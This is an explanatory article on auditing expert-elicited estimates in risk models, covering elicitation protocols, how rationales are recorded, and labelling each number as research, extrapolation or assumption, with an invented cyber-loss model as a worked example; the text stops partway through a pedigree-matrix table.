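# Auditing expert estimates: tracing each number to research, extrapolation or assumption

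## What an elicited estimate is and what an evidence audit checks

Nobody has collected data on many of the quantities in risk models, so analysts ask experts to estimate them. An elicited estimate is a number that an expert gives in answer to a defined question, usually with a range around it. An elicitation protocol is the set procedure analysts follow to question the experts, record their judgements and combine them. Formal elicitation became popular in engineering risk assessment after the 1960s and has since spread to food safety, health economics and conservation.

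An evidence audit follows the elicitation. For each estimate, the auditor checks what it is based on, whether the stated source supports it, and how much the model's result depends on it.

### Why models contain expert numbers

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) sorts the evidence for a risk model into published primary research, raw data from national and international databases, and expert knowledge. Research and databases tend to lack information on conditions specific to one region or season, what factories actually do with food, and risks that have yet to emerge.

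Health economists face the same gaps when they judge whether a new treatment is worth its price. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) distinguish between having no experimental evidence, where the expert draws on clinical experience, and having a trial in a different population, where the expert has to extrapolate its result to the population of interest. They cite a review that found expert judgement in 23 of 25 company submissions to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises treatments for the health service in England.

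Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, insist that expert judgement should not replace empirical data, and that analysts should use it only when other data are insufficient and more are unlikely to become available. This is good advice about when to ask experts for estimates, but it does little to control how those estimates are used once they are in a model. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, observe that many fields treat expert judgement as a last resort, yet decision-makers may then use it just as they would empirical data, and in many cases no data ever arrive to replace it.

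### What the expert hands over

A best guess alone is of limited use because it doesn't show how far off it might be. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method in which the expert gives four answers in order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, usually between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The extremes come first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay close to it.

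The confidence level makes the range testable. If an expert claims 70% confidence on ten similar questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value. Experts often do worse than they claim. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, mentions studies in which people gave ranges they considered 95% certain, but perhaps as few as 65% contained the true value. He also doubts that people take much notice of the percentage. On a training course, he asked some participants for a driving time to Heathrow airport that they were 95% confident of beating, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes, though he admits that this was a single small sample.

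Because experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not directly comparable, and the analyst has to put them on one scale, typically 80% or 90%. Write L for the lowest value, U for the highest, B for the best guess, C for the expert's confidence and S for the common level. The new ends are then

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert is 60% confident in a range of 20 to 100, with a best guess of 40. Stretching that range in simple proportion to reach 80% confidence gives roughly 13 to 120. An auditor who finds 13 and 120 in the results won't find them in the expert's own answer. The proportional stretch is the analyst's assumption, chosen because it is easy to explain, and the experts get a chance to correct the new range if it misstates what they believe.

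The last part of an elicited estimate is the rationale, the expert's written reasons for it. Bojke and colleagues compared 16 sets of elicitation guidelines and found that all of them agreed on only a few points, one of which was that experts should give rationales. The rationale matters most for an audit because everything else the expert supplies is a number, and an auditor can't tell from a number alone where it came from.

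### Four protocols and how they combine answers

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. Experts answer privately, see one another's answers under code names, and discuss them with a facilitator. They then answer privately again, and the analyst averages these second answers. The experts don't have to agree, because the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence.

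The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, aims at a joint answer instead. It is a package of documents, templates and software for running a workshop. Beforehand, the organisers gather the relevant studies and data into an evidence dossier, which every expert reads and may add to. At the workshop, each expert privately writes down a plausible range and then, usually, a median and quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The facilitator reveals the answers, the experts debate them with the dossier in front of them, and the group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion.

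In a Delphi study, the experts usually don't meet. They fill in a questionnaire, receive an anonymized summary of the others' answers, and then fill in the questionnaire again. After two or more rounds, the analyst pools the final answers. EFSA adapted the method to collect ranges as well as single estimates.

Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts answer these alongside the questions of interest. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for instance, the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, while the questions of interest concerned future changes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports critics' objection that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions.

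The simplest way to combine answers is to give each of *n* experts a weight of 1/*n*, but one extreme answer can then distort the average. In a case from the IDEA guide, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, a predator of coral, on one reef. All but one of the experts put it at 0.50 or lower, yet the average was 10.16 because the remaining expert's answer was very high. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

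O'Hagan asks whose probability distribution each combined result represents, and a weighted average represents nobody's. If one expert took a figure from a published trial and four others guessed, the average has no single basis, so the auditor must go back to the five separate answers and their rationales.

Which protocol works best is an open question. O'Hagan thinks it is impossible to say on present evidence, and Hanea and colleagues know of no adequately powered experiment that compares IDEA, SHELF and the Classical Model. Some individual steps have decent support, such as averaging the estimates of a diverse group, which tends to beat relying on a single well-credentialed expert. But a respected protocol's name on a study is weak grounds for trusting any particular number in it.

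### Procedure, evidence and accuracy

Knowing that a number "came from a structured elicitation" doesn't establish that it is well founded or right, though readers may assume so. Whether the team followed its procedure, whether the number has evidence behind it, and whether it proves accurate are separate questions that need different material to answer.

A procedure check needs the protocol and the record of what people did. EFSA makes the group that runs the elicitation responsible for documenting that it kept to the protocol. Such a check can reveal serious problems. When EFSA first tried its version of Delphi, O'Hagan recounts, the experts received detailed instructions by email, but their answers made it clear that they had either not read them or not fully understood them. He also describes a workshop he ran himself, where the group settled on a probability of 0.2 for one outcome, which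 looked low beside most of the experts' private answers. The group gave its reasons when questioned, but the written record omits the exchange, so a reader will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

Five experts can complete every step of SHELF, with an able facilitator and flawless paperwork, even when nothing in the dossier bears on the quantity they are estimating. An evidence audit checks what each estimate is based on. The auditor gives it a basis label of research if a source measured the quantity, extrapolation if a source measured something related and a stated inference connects the two, or assumption if nobody offers a measurement. For ordinary data, EFSA already requires its assessors to reference everything they use, including unpublished data and personal communications, and to evaluate its relevance and quality.

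Accuracy is different again, because scoring it requires the true value. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 participants in eight groups 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and water temperature, and waited for the monitoring programmes to report. Then they scored accuracy (how far the best guess lay from the truth), calibration (how often the range contained the truth) and informativeness (how narrow the range was). Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another, because a very wide range will nearly always contain the truth but be of little use.

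Most risk modellers have no such opportunity. They asked experts because the data were unavailable, and the data often remain so. Hemming and colleagues, who advocate structured protocols, concede in their practical guide that using one "does not guarantee accurate estimates".

The checks can easily give different results for the same number. A guess may turn out to be correct, while a figure copied faithfully from a sound study may be far off because conditions changed after the study ended. Estimates with good evidence behind them are probably more accurate on the whole, but that needs to be tested against outcomes, because a clean evidence audit does not establish it.

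### A formula with four inputs

In an invented example, an analyst has four expert estimates for a model of how much money an industry loses to hackers each year.

| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 50 | 10 to 250 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Loss per successful attempt | $200,000 | $100,000 to $400,000 |

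The model multiplies them:

yearly loss = 50 × 20 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million

Fifty attackers making 20 attempts each produce 1,000 attempts, of which 50 succeed at a cost of $200,000 each, for a total loss of $10 million. The loss would be $300,000 if all four inputs were at the bottom of their ranges and $320 million if all were at the top. Both results are unlikely because they require all four inputs to be at the same extreme at once.

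The loss is $10 million whether investigators spent years counting the 50 attackers and an expert guessed the 5% on the spot, or a large study measured the 5% and the expert guessed the 50. If the true value of either input is double the figure in the table, the loss doubles to $20 million, regardless of which input was measured. The ranges don't show which input was measured either, because an expert can put a narrow range around a guess and a careful study can yield a wide one.

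Real models have the same structure. The workshop O'Hagan describes was part of Horizon 2035, a British project on future demand for health services. The analysts wanted to estimate the number of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over in 2035. They multiplied three quantities: the rate of such conditions in 2012, the projected population in that age group, and the change in the rate by 2035. They had fairly good data for the 2012 rate and official projections for the population, but the change in the rate came from five experts at a one-day meeting. The result alone doesn't show what each quantity contributed.

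### Declared and disguised assumptions

A model's arithmetic doesn't show where an input came from, so the people who write up the model have to record it. If they do, an assumption is not a fault, because a model needs a value for every input. In Horizon 2035, the experts gave judgements for three age groups, and the analysts filled in the ages between by drawing a smooth curve. The distribution that the group finally accepted also ruled out any fall in the rate of more than 2%. O'Hagan, the facilitator, pointed this out, and the experts thought such a fall unlikely enough to ignore. The write-up states both assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with them can substitute others and see what changes.

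An analyst might write that no data exist on the success rate in the loss model, that the 5% used is a working assumption, and that the true figure might be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Or the analyst might write that research shows 5% of attempts succeed, and cite a report that contains no such figure. The second version is an unsupported estimate, because its claimed basis does not exist. Both versions give a yearly loss of $10 million, but readers of the second have no reason to question the 5%, nobody thinks it worth paying for a study to measure it, and the next modeller may well cite this model as the source.

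This can happen without dishonesty, because people forget where a figure came from or a "perhaps" is lost between the expert's notes and the final table. The University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty*, which explains why O'Hagan and Oakley developed SHELF, warns that false assumptions easily "remain unstated or unchallenged" and lead to bad decisions. A declared assumption can still be wrong, but readers who know it is an assumption can challenge it. The real success rate might be 0.5% rather than the declared 5%, for example, which would make the yearly loss $1 million.

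## What to record when experts give their estimates

An auditor can only check what somebody wrote down. For each number in a model, the file should include the exact question, the evidence dossier, each expert's first and revised answers, a rationale, the sources with page or table numbers, and any calculation used to get from a source to the estimate. Most of this is easy to save during the elicitation but hard to recover a year later.

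### A record for one number

The table shows what one expert's record might look like for one of the four inputs to the invented loss model, the share of attempts that succeed. The survey in the table is also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Of the attempts that hackers make on firms in this industry in 2027, what percentage will cost the firm money? An attempt is a deliberate campaign against one firm. Automated scanning doesn't count. |
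| Expert and date | Expert C, 4 March 2026 |
| Evidence supplied | Dossier, version 2 |
| First answer | 4%, range 2% to 6%, 80% confident |
| Revised answer | 5%, range 3% to 8%, 80% confident |
| Reason for revising | Expert A pointed out that the survey covers only banks |
| Source | Survey of attempts on banks, page 31, table 6: 24 of 600 succeeded |
| Calculation | 24 ÷ 600 = 4%; 4% × 1.25 = 5% |
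| Rationale, best guess | These firms spend less on security than banks. The increase of a quarter is a personal judgement, no source. |
| Rationale, low end | Lowest yearly figure in the same survey, page 32 |
| Rationale, high end | Double the rate for banks, in case defences are much worse than expected. No source. |

An auditor can confirm the 24 successes on page 31 of the survey and redo the arithmetic. The survey supports a rate of 4%, which would make the yearly loss $8 million. The other $2 million of the model's $10 million comes from the expert's unsourced increase to 5%. If the file had contained only "5%, survey of banks", the auditor would have found 4% in the survey and could not have told whether the difference was an adjustment or a copying error.

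The wording of the question matters because experts can read the same word differently. Someone who counts every fraudulent email as an attempt will give a far lower success rate than someone who counts whole campaigns. The model also multiplies this rate by the number of attempts per attacker, so both inputs have to use the same definition of an attempt. Baker, Gilioli and colleagues (2019), in *Report on the methodology applied by EFSA to provide a quantitative assessment*, had to define "yield loss" in two ways. For an annual crop it meant the reduction in the weight of the harvest, but for trees in a city, which nobody harvests, it meant the loss of benefits such as recreation and cleaner air.

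The record should include each expert's first answer, any revised answer and the reason for the change. Without all three, readers can't tell whether an expert revised because of a good argument or because a senior colleague favoured a higher number. The revised answer is also not always the better one. Bojke and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants saw a summary of the group's answers and could then change their own. They found no evidence that participants who changed their answers differed in accuracy from those who didn't.

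Analysts also need the sources to avoid counting the same data twice. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Soares, Sharples and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies that used elicitation in health economic models. Some of these combined the experts' estimates with published data by Bayesian updating, which revises an initial belief in light of new evidence. This is sound only if the experts didn't use the published data to form their estimates. An analyst who combined Expert C's 5% with the bank survey would count the same 600 attempts twice, and the result would look more certain than it is.

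### What goes into the evidence dossier

The dossier gives every expert the same evidence, so that their answers don't differ merely because one has read more. *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed advice on compiling one. It is written for companies that ask the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) to approve a treatment and have to estimate how many patients will be alive years after the trial ended. The dossier should define the quantities and the patients concerned. It should include the trial's survival curve, with its uncertainty and the number of patients still under observation at each point; death rates for people of the same age and sex in the general population; and the main outside studies.

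Oakley and colleagues would leave out of the experts' dossier any curves that statistical models have projected beyond the trial. Experts who see such a curve tend to give estimates close to it, and the analyst may then cite their agreement as support for the model. Experts should see the projections, if at all, only after giving their own numbers. An auditor who finds a projection in the dossier should consider that an expert's "independent" estimate may be copied from the model's output.

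The team should also record who chose the studies and how they searched. In *Using Expert Elicitation to Adjust Published Intervention Effects*, two academic health economists prepared the evidence and also ran the sessions. This is practical for a small team, but it means the same two people chose what the experts read and steered what they discussed. Copies of the sources are also worth keeping, because web pages change and reports disappear. When Baker and colleagues judged an article relevant, they stored the full text in EFSA's own document system.

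A dossier shows that a study was available to Expert C, but not that Expert C used it, so each number still needs its own rationale.

### How EFSA gets from evidence to a number

Baker and colleagues describe the procedure in use. European law required the Commission to list the plant pests that most deserved attention, and EFSA supplied estimates for 28 candidates, including how much of a crop each would destroy and how fast it would spread. A group, usually of four or five people, assessed each pest.

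They first decided whether they needed elicitation at all. They relied on statistics only where they had a solid body of figures, such as official European surveys, and took the uncertainty from the data. If the data on one crop were incomplete, they could estimate several related crops together, such as all citrus fruits, though this might require expert judgement about the differences between them. An auditor should look closely at these pooled estimates, since they resemble plain statistics but may contain a judgement. In all other cases, the group went through five steps:

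1. They reviewed the scenario. For crop losses, they assumed that the pest had already spread as far as it could and that nobody was trying to eradicate it.
2. They discussed tables of the available evidence, asking how relevant each item was, whether it held only for a certain climate or plant variety, and whether its results needed recalculating. They ended with a list of the evidence and its weaknesses.
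3. They listed the overall uncertainties, including gaps in the evidence.
4. Each expert privately judged five values: a very low and a very high one (the 1st and 99th percentiles), the median and the two quartiles. The group then agreed on the extremes, followed by the middle values, and wrote down its reasoning. An analyst fitted a smooth curve to the five agreed values, and the group reviewed it.
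5. They stated the central estimate and a 95% range in non-technical language.

In step 4, the group explains in writing what conditions would produce a very high value, what would produce a very low one, why the median lies where it does, and how precise the group thinks it is. Most teams record less than this. Each pest's report also includes the evidence tables in an appendix, and EFSA posts the reports on Zenodo, an open repository.

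An evidence audit would still need more. The reasoning is the group's, and the outputs that Baker and colleagues list for step 4 don't explicitly include the private answers. They also say that naming the key sources "may help" to support the median, but they don't require it. A reader might therefore learn why the group thought a heavy loss was possible, but not which study, if any, suggested the figure.

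*Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (Jeger, Bragard and colleagues, 2018) lets assessors choose how finely to divide the problem. Experts can directly judge a whole stage, such as the spread of a pest, or the assessors can split it into smaller steps and model them. Splitting a stage produces more numbers to document, but each is easier to compare with a study, because few studies measure a whole stage.

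These records also matter outside the agency. In *Welfare of broilers on farm*, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) recommended that European farmers, who rear about 6 billion chickens a year, keep no more than 11 kg of birds per square metre. The researchers used expert elicitation to assess how crowding affects foot lesions and walking, and a separate behavioural model to estimate how much space the birds need. A farmer who disputes the limit needs to know which parts came from experts' judgement and which from the model.

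### What health guidance requires on rationales

Bojke and colleagues summarize a reference protocol for elicitation in health care, funded by the UK's Medical Research Council. Teams should collect the experts' rationales, record them after the elicitation and include them in the documentation. They must also justify their own choices of method. As summarized, the rule on rationales covers how the experts made their judgements but doesn't require a source for each number.

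Oakley and colleagues want companies to report both the individual and the combined judgements, describe the dossier in full, and give enough detail for someone else to repeat the exercise. They would publish the experts' names, expertise and conflicts of interest but keep individual answers anonymous. With code names, an auditor can follow Expert C's answers from first to last without knowing who Expert C is.

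One of their recommendations comes close to an evidence audit. If experts estimate survival at several points in time, the company should state whether the additional estimates are based on further knowledge or mainly on the expectation that a survival curve looks smooth. For example, an expert may know from practice roughly how many patients live for five years, then get the twenty-year figure by extending the curve.

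Some teams report against a published checklist. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures*, an elicitation study about spotting spinal fractures on scans, includes one as an online supplement. Forsyth et al. (2025) compiled a list of 13 components from existing protocols and graded whether studies reported each one completely, partially or not at all. The list includes the experts' rationale but has no component specifically for the source of each number. A team could probably satisfy the rationale component with "based on clinical experience", which gives an auditor almost nothing to check. Forsyth et al. also warn that a well-reported study doesn't necessarily have good methods.

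### What published reports leave out

Forsyth et al. searched for structured elicitations of long-term survival and found six published studies. They also examined 35 recent NICE cancer appraisals, four of which (11%) had used structured elicitation. Most of the others had consulted experts less formally, and Oakley and colleagues note that companies often summarize such a consultation in a single sentence. The table shows the results for the six studies alongside some from the earlier review of 21.

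| What the published report contains | Review | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' rationales recorded | Forsyth et al. | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Dossier given to the experts | Forsyth et al. | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Dossier published | Forsyth et al. | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | Forsyth et al. | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Explicit account of training | Soares and colleagues | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Recruitment rate | Soares and colleagues | 0 of 21 (0%) |
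| Missing answers to individual questions | Soares and colleagues | 0 of 21 (0%) |

The percentages are based on six studies, so a single extra study would change them considerably. The figure for rationales is even less reliable, because the two studies that recorded them, by Ayers and colleagues and by Cope and colleagues, had many authors in common, so it may reflect the habits of one research team.

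A missing item may also exist in an unpublished file. Two of the four NICE appraisals appear to have summarized the rationales in unpublished appendices. Forsyth et al. didn't ask authors for missing information, because they wanted to know what an ordinary reader could learn. Their results are therefore good evidence that outsiders can't audit most of these estimates, but much weaker evidence about what records the teams kept.

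Soares and colleagues cite one study whose researchers asked experts for the basis of their answers, to find out what evidence the experts had considered and how much they knew. Soares and colleagues didn't count how many studies lacked rationales.

### When to ask for reasons, and how many

The MRC protocol's phrase "after the elicitation" could mean five minutes later or five months later. An expert who is asked months later may search for a study that agrees with the number and sincerely offer it as the source. An auditor would then find that the study exists and supports the number, and would wrongly conclude that the number came from it.

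Asking experts later what they based their estimates on takes less work, because the analyst can run the model first and ask only about the inputs that affect the result. A later search may also turn up better evidence than the expert had, but that evidence is new support for the number and should have a separate, dated entry in the file. It is best to record the expert's original source when they give the estimate. Ayers and colleagues did this by asking experts which information they had mainly used for their individual judgements. In one of the NICE appraisals, experts typed their reasons into a free-text box, and the answers helped to explain why their estimates differed.

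The main objection to collecting all this is the time it takes. In one study reviewed by Soares and colleagues, experts estimated 18 quantities in two hours, or less than seven minutes each, after two hours of training. Oakley and colleagues allow about 15 minutes per quantity for private judgements, so 18 quantities would take four and a half hours before any discussion. If experts gave five values for each quantity, as in EFSA's procedure, and wrote a separate rationale for every value, each expert would have to write 90 rationales for 18 quantities. They would probably tire and start repeating themselves well before the end.

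A shorter form would be enough for most inputs, with one source and one sentence for the best guess and a few words for each end of the range. Quantities that rest on the same study can share an entry, and the team can save longer explanations for the inputs that most affect the result. The form should also offer "no source" as an ordinary answer, because without it an expert who has made an honest guess may feel obliged to find a citation. Where a number needs a fuller explanation, an interview is likely to work better than a questionnaire, since Oakley and colleagues find that written justifications in surveys can be terse.

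Asking for reasons might also change the estimate. Expert C might notice while writing that the survey covers only banks, or might abandon a sound hunch because it is hard to put into words. Bojke and colleagues' three experiments tested two ways of eliciting a range of probabilities, extrapolation to a different population, and revision after feedback, so they don't settle whether giving reasons changes estimates. A team can look for the effect in its own work by taking the number first, then asking for reasons, then letting the expert change the number, and keeping both versions. To separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of reconsidering, it could ask a random half of the experts to reconsider without writing reasons.

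Even when experts explain their estimates, the numbers don't always match the reasons they give. In one study that Soares and colleagues reviewed, extremely certain probability estimates came with the comment "I don't know, this isn't my area of research".

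## Labelling each estimate as research, extrapolation or assumption

Once the record is complete, the auditor can give each number its basis label. The label describes how the number relates to its source, not how good the source or the expert is. The auditor would therefore label a figure from a careless survey of the right quantity as research, and a shrewd guess by the best person in the field as an assumption.

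### Three questions, in order

1. Does the record name a source, and can someone other than the expert find it? If the expert names no source, the number is an assumption. If the expert names one that nobody can find, the number is an unsupported estimate.
2. Did the source measure this quantity? It has to match the question in what it counted, among whom, where and when. If it matches, or the differences are too small to matter, the number is research.
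3. What inference leads from the source to this number? If the expert gave one, the number is an extrapolation. If the source measured something else and the expert didn't explain the connection, the number is unsupported until somebody does.

The second question is much easier to answer if the elicitation defined the quantity precisely. Jeger and colleagues ask pest assessors to define each variable as something measurable, such as the number of infected plants that arrive at EU ports in one year. An auditor can compare an estimate of that number with a port inspection report, but would find it hard to check an estimate of "the scale of infected imports".

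A figure is a measurement only if somebody counted or observed the quantity. If a consultancy writes that "in our view" 5% of attempts succeed, an expert who cites that figure is citing the consultancy's assumption. A forecast isn't a measurement either. In the Horizon 2035 model, the 2012 rate of long-term conditions would count as research, while the official population projection for 2035 is an extrapolation, though a respectable one. The label for the experts' estimate of the change in that rate would depend on the reasons they wrote down.

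Most questions in a risk model concern the future, which no source has measured, so the research label would be useless if it required a direct measurement. An expert who uses a 2025 survey for a question about 2027 can keep the label if the record explains why two years should make no real difference. The label depends on whether the figure needs adjusting, not on whether the expert adjusted it. An expert who applies the success rate for banks unchanged to another industry has in effect multiplied it by one, and has to justify that multiplier just as Expert C had to justify 1.25.

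The third question must also be applied strictly, because anyone can present a guess as a multiple of some measured number. The expert has to explain why the measured thing is relevant and why the adjustment goes up rather than down. If the size of the adjustment has no source, it gets its own line and label. Expert C's point about security spending makes the 5% an extrapolation from the bank survey, but the factor of 1.25 used to calculate it is an assumption. Auditors may well disagree about how good an inference has to be, so a team should measure how often its auditors disagree.

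### Cases that are hard to label

Experts often rely on their own casework. Suppose an investigator says that about one break-in attempt in 20 succeeds "in my experience". She may be right, but nobody else can count the cases she remembers, so the label is assumption. If she has a file of 300 attempts, 15 of them successful, and a colleague can open it and count them, she has a source. But firms tend to call an investigator after a break-in has worked, so her file probably contains too high a share of successes, and once she corrects for this, her figure is an extrapolation.

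Investigators may find the label "assumption" insulting, since it treats an estimate based on 20 years of casework the same as a guess. The auditor can add a few words, such as "assumption, from 20 years of investigating break-ins", but shouldn't change the label. Otherwise a confident memory would count as research, even though readers couldn't check it.

Unpublished data count as a source if the auditor can see them, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The record should give the file's name, date and holder. If the company holding the data refuses access, the estimate is unsupported, even though the expert may be telling the truth. The expert can then withdraw the citation and declare the number an assumption. This is a weaker claim, but readers don't have to trust a file they can't see.

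An average of several sources is research only if all of them measured the quantity being estimated. Three surveys of the industry that average 5% would qualify. A bank survey at 4% and a hospital survey at 6% also average 5%, but that figure is an extrapolation, because neither survey covered the industry and the expert is inferring that it lies halfway between the two. If one of the averaged figures is a guess, the auditor should recalculate the average without it. Adding a guess of 11% to the 4% and 6% raises the average from 5% to 7%, and an average that changes this much because of a guess should be labelled an assumption.

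A number that the analyst calculates from other estimates has no basis of its own. The $10 million yearly loss is calculated correctly, but multiplying four numbers adds no evidence for any of them. Ideally, the analyst should print the inputs' labels next to the result. If only one word fits, it should be the weakest of those labels, although this understates the support for a total in which the assumed part hardly matters. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives climate scientists a related rule: when one finding depends on another, they should evaluate each separately, so that a well-understood effect doesn't hide doubts about its cause.

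Assumptions can also depend on each other. Best Practice and Impact's *Sample assumptions log*, an invented example for British government analysts, lists 11 assumptions about university data and, for each one, the other entries it depends on. Entry 2, that the data leave out no population group, depends on entry 9, that the data are complete, and entry 9 depends on entry 2. An auditor who follows these references will never reach a source.

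### Separate labels for the best guess and the range

An expert can take the best guess from a good study and make up the range around it. Labelling both as research would make readers think that somebody had measured how bad things could get. This matters because people often use risk models to look at bad cases, which come from the ends of the ranges.

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors who give a range to explain its basis, including what determines the outer limits. Government logs nearly do this. The sample log has separate columns for a value, its range and its distribution, but only one column for the basis. Its one numerical entry is a correlation of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1, between dropout rates and the social grade of the areas students come from. The stated basis is "statistical analysis of past data". The log doesn't show whether the analysis also produced the 0.1 or somebody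 added it as a convenient round number.

Some databases deliberately use different bases for a central figure and its range. Ecoinvent, which analysts use to assess the environmental impact of products, holds a single figure for each material or emission. As PRé Sustainability's *Improved pedigree matrix approach for ecoinvent* explains, the uncertainty often can't be derived directly, so analysts set it from scores for the quality of the data. Andreas Ciroth and colleagues later used empirical data to refine the factors that turn these scores into uncertainty, which gave the ranges a better basis but added no evidence for the central figures.

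Even a range from a study may cover only part of the uncertainty. If 40 of 800 attempts in a survey succeeded, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of about 3.5% to 6.5%. This range allows for chance in which attempts the survey included, but not for firms that hid their losses or hackers who changed their methods after the survey. An expert is probably right to widen the range for such reasons, but the extra width is a judgement and needs its own label.

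Separate labels add a little work. One label for the best guess and one for the range are usually enough, and the auditor can label each end of the range separately when the two ends have different bases.

### The labels for the loss model

The 5% success rate is recorded for Expert C as an extrapolation from banks. Suppose the team finds a 2025 survey of the right industry a month later, in which 40 of 800 attempts succeeded. If the experts see no reason to expect a different rate in 2027, the number is still 5%, but its label changes to research. The table shows the labels for all four inputs after this change. The sources, like the model, are invented.

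| Input | Best guess | Reason for the label | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 50: assumption | Nobody has counted them, and the expert chose a round number. | 10 to 250: assumption. The expert divided and multiplied 50 by five. |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20: extrapolation | Seized records show that groups attacking hospitals made about 40 attempts a year each. This industry has half as many targets, so the expert halved the figure. | 10 to 40: the top is the hospital rate without the reduction, an extrapolation. The bottom has no source and is an assumption. |
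| Share of attempts that succeed | 5%: research | A survey of this industry found 40 successes in 800 attempts. | 3% to 8%: the bottom is an extrapolation from the bank survey. The top is an assumption. |
| Loss per successful attempt | $200,000: research | Firms in this industry must report every loss to a regulator, and this is the average of last year's reports. | $100,000 to $400,000: assumption. The expert halved and doubled the average. |

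Expert C set the top of the success range at 8% by doubling the measured rate for banks. The doubling was a precaution and wasn't inferred from anything known about this industry's defences. A safety margin like this is an assumption, even when the original number comes from a study.

Two of the four best guesses come from research, but neither end of any range does. Labelling only the best guesses would make half the model look well founded, even though nobody has measured how far any input could stray. The range for attackers alone takes the yearly loss from $2 million to $50 million, and an expert set that range by dividing and multiplying the best guess by five. Round multiples like this are a warning sign for auditors, because real data rarely lie at exactly half and double the average.

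A reader who doubts the $10 million should look first at the number of attackers, the only best guess with no source at all.

### Assumptions logs in British government

No published elicitation protocol appears to use these three labels, and no study seems to have reported what share of its experts' numbers would fall under each. The nearest equivalents are probably the assumptions logs that British government analysts keep. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) states that an assumptions log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The sign-off is a useful addition to an audit record because it makes a named person answerable for a guess.

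Analysts often rate each entry red, amber or green. The template *Assumptions and caveats log* (2021) uses definitions from the Home Office, while Best Practice and Impact has its own.

| Rating | Home Office definition | Best Practice and Impact definition |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reliable, and well understood or documented; at best a recent, validated set of data | Validated, current data; robust method; little or no transformation; narrow range |
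| Amber | Some evidence, from a source with poor methods to a good source that is a few years old | Robust method but limited data, or data that needed a lot of transformation; fairly wide range |
| Red | Little evidence, from an opinion to a limited source with poor methods | No source, or an unclear or unreliable one; weak method; wide or unknown range |

The colours partly overlap with the three labels. Data that needed a lot of transformation are much like an extrapolation, and a number with no source is an assumption. But the colours combine what a number is based on with how good that basis is. A guess and a small, badly run survey can both be red under the Home Office definitions, so the colour doesn't show whether someone needs to run a first survey or a better one. Best Practice and Impact also counts the width of the range, so an analyst could improve a guess's rating by claiming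 to be more certain about it.

The colours can also conflict with the stated basis. Of the 11 entries in the sample log, five are green, three amber and three red. Two of the green entries have "team opinion" as their only basis, while all three red ones are "validated from data provider". A reader who looked only at the colours would probably misjudge which entries were based on opinion and which on validated data. The ratings may still be defensible, because the green entries link to supporting statistics. The example is invented, so these proportions don't show what real logs contain.

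Auditors should also be careful with the word "assumption" in these logs, because it can include research. In *Energy security and net zero modelling*, a set of templates and guidance from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, an assumption can be a historical data point, a conversion factor or a method of extrapolation. All four inputs to the loss model would be assumptions in that sense, including the two that are research. The word doesn't show whether an input has a source, but the department does ask reviewers, in its *Quality Assurance Guidance for models* (2025), whether anyone has checked the input data against the primary reference.

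Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide* warns that assumptions without evidence are "of little use". This is sensible as advice to look for evidence, but it is too strong for inputs that nobody has measured, such as the figure of 50 attackers.

### The NUSAP pedigree matrix

In 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a more detailed scheme called NUSAP, named after the five things they wanted to see with every important number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the range, assessment is a judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree describes how people produced it. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later developed the method for environmental models in the Netherlands.

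Analysts score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria, which they choose to suit the kind of information. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, uses emissions data as an example.

| Score | Proxy: how close is the thing measured to the thing wanted? | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments or large samples, measured directly | Best practice in an established field | Compared with independent measurements of the same variable |
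| 3 | Good fit | Small samples, measured directly | Reliable and widely accepted | Compared with independent measurements of a closely related variable |
| 2 | Well correlated | Modelled or derived data | Acceptable, but with limited agreement on its reliability | Compared with measurements that aren't independent |
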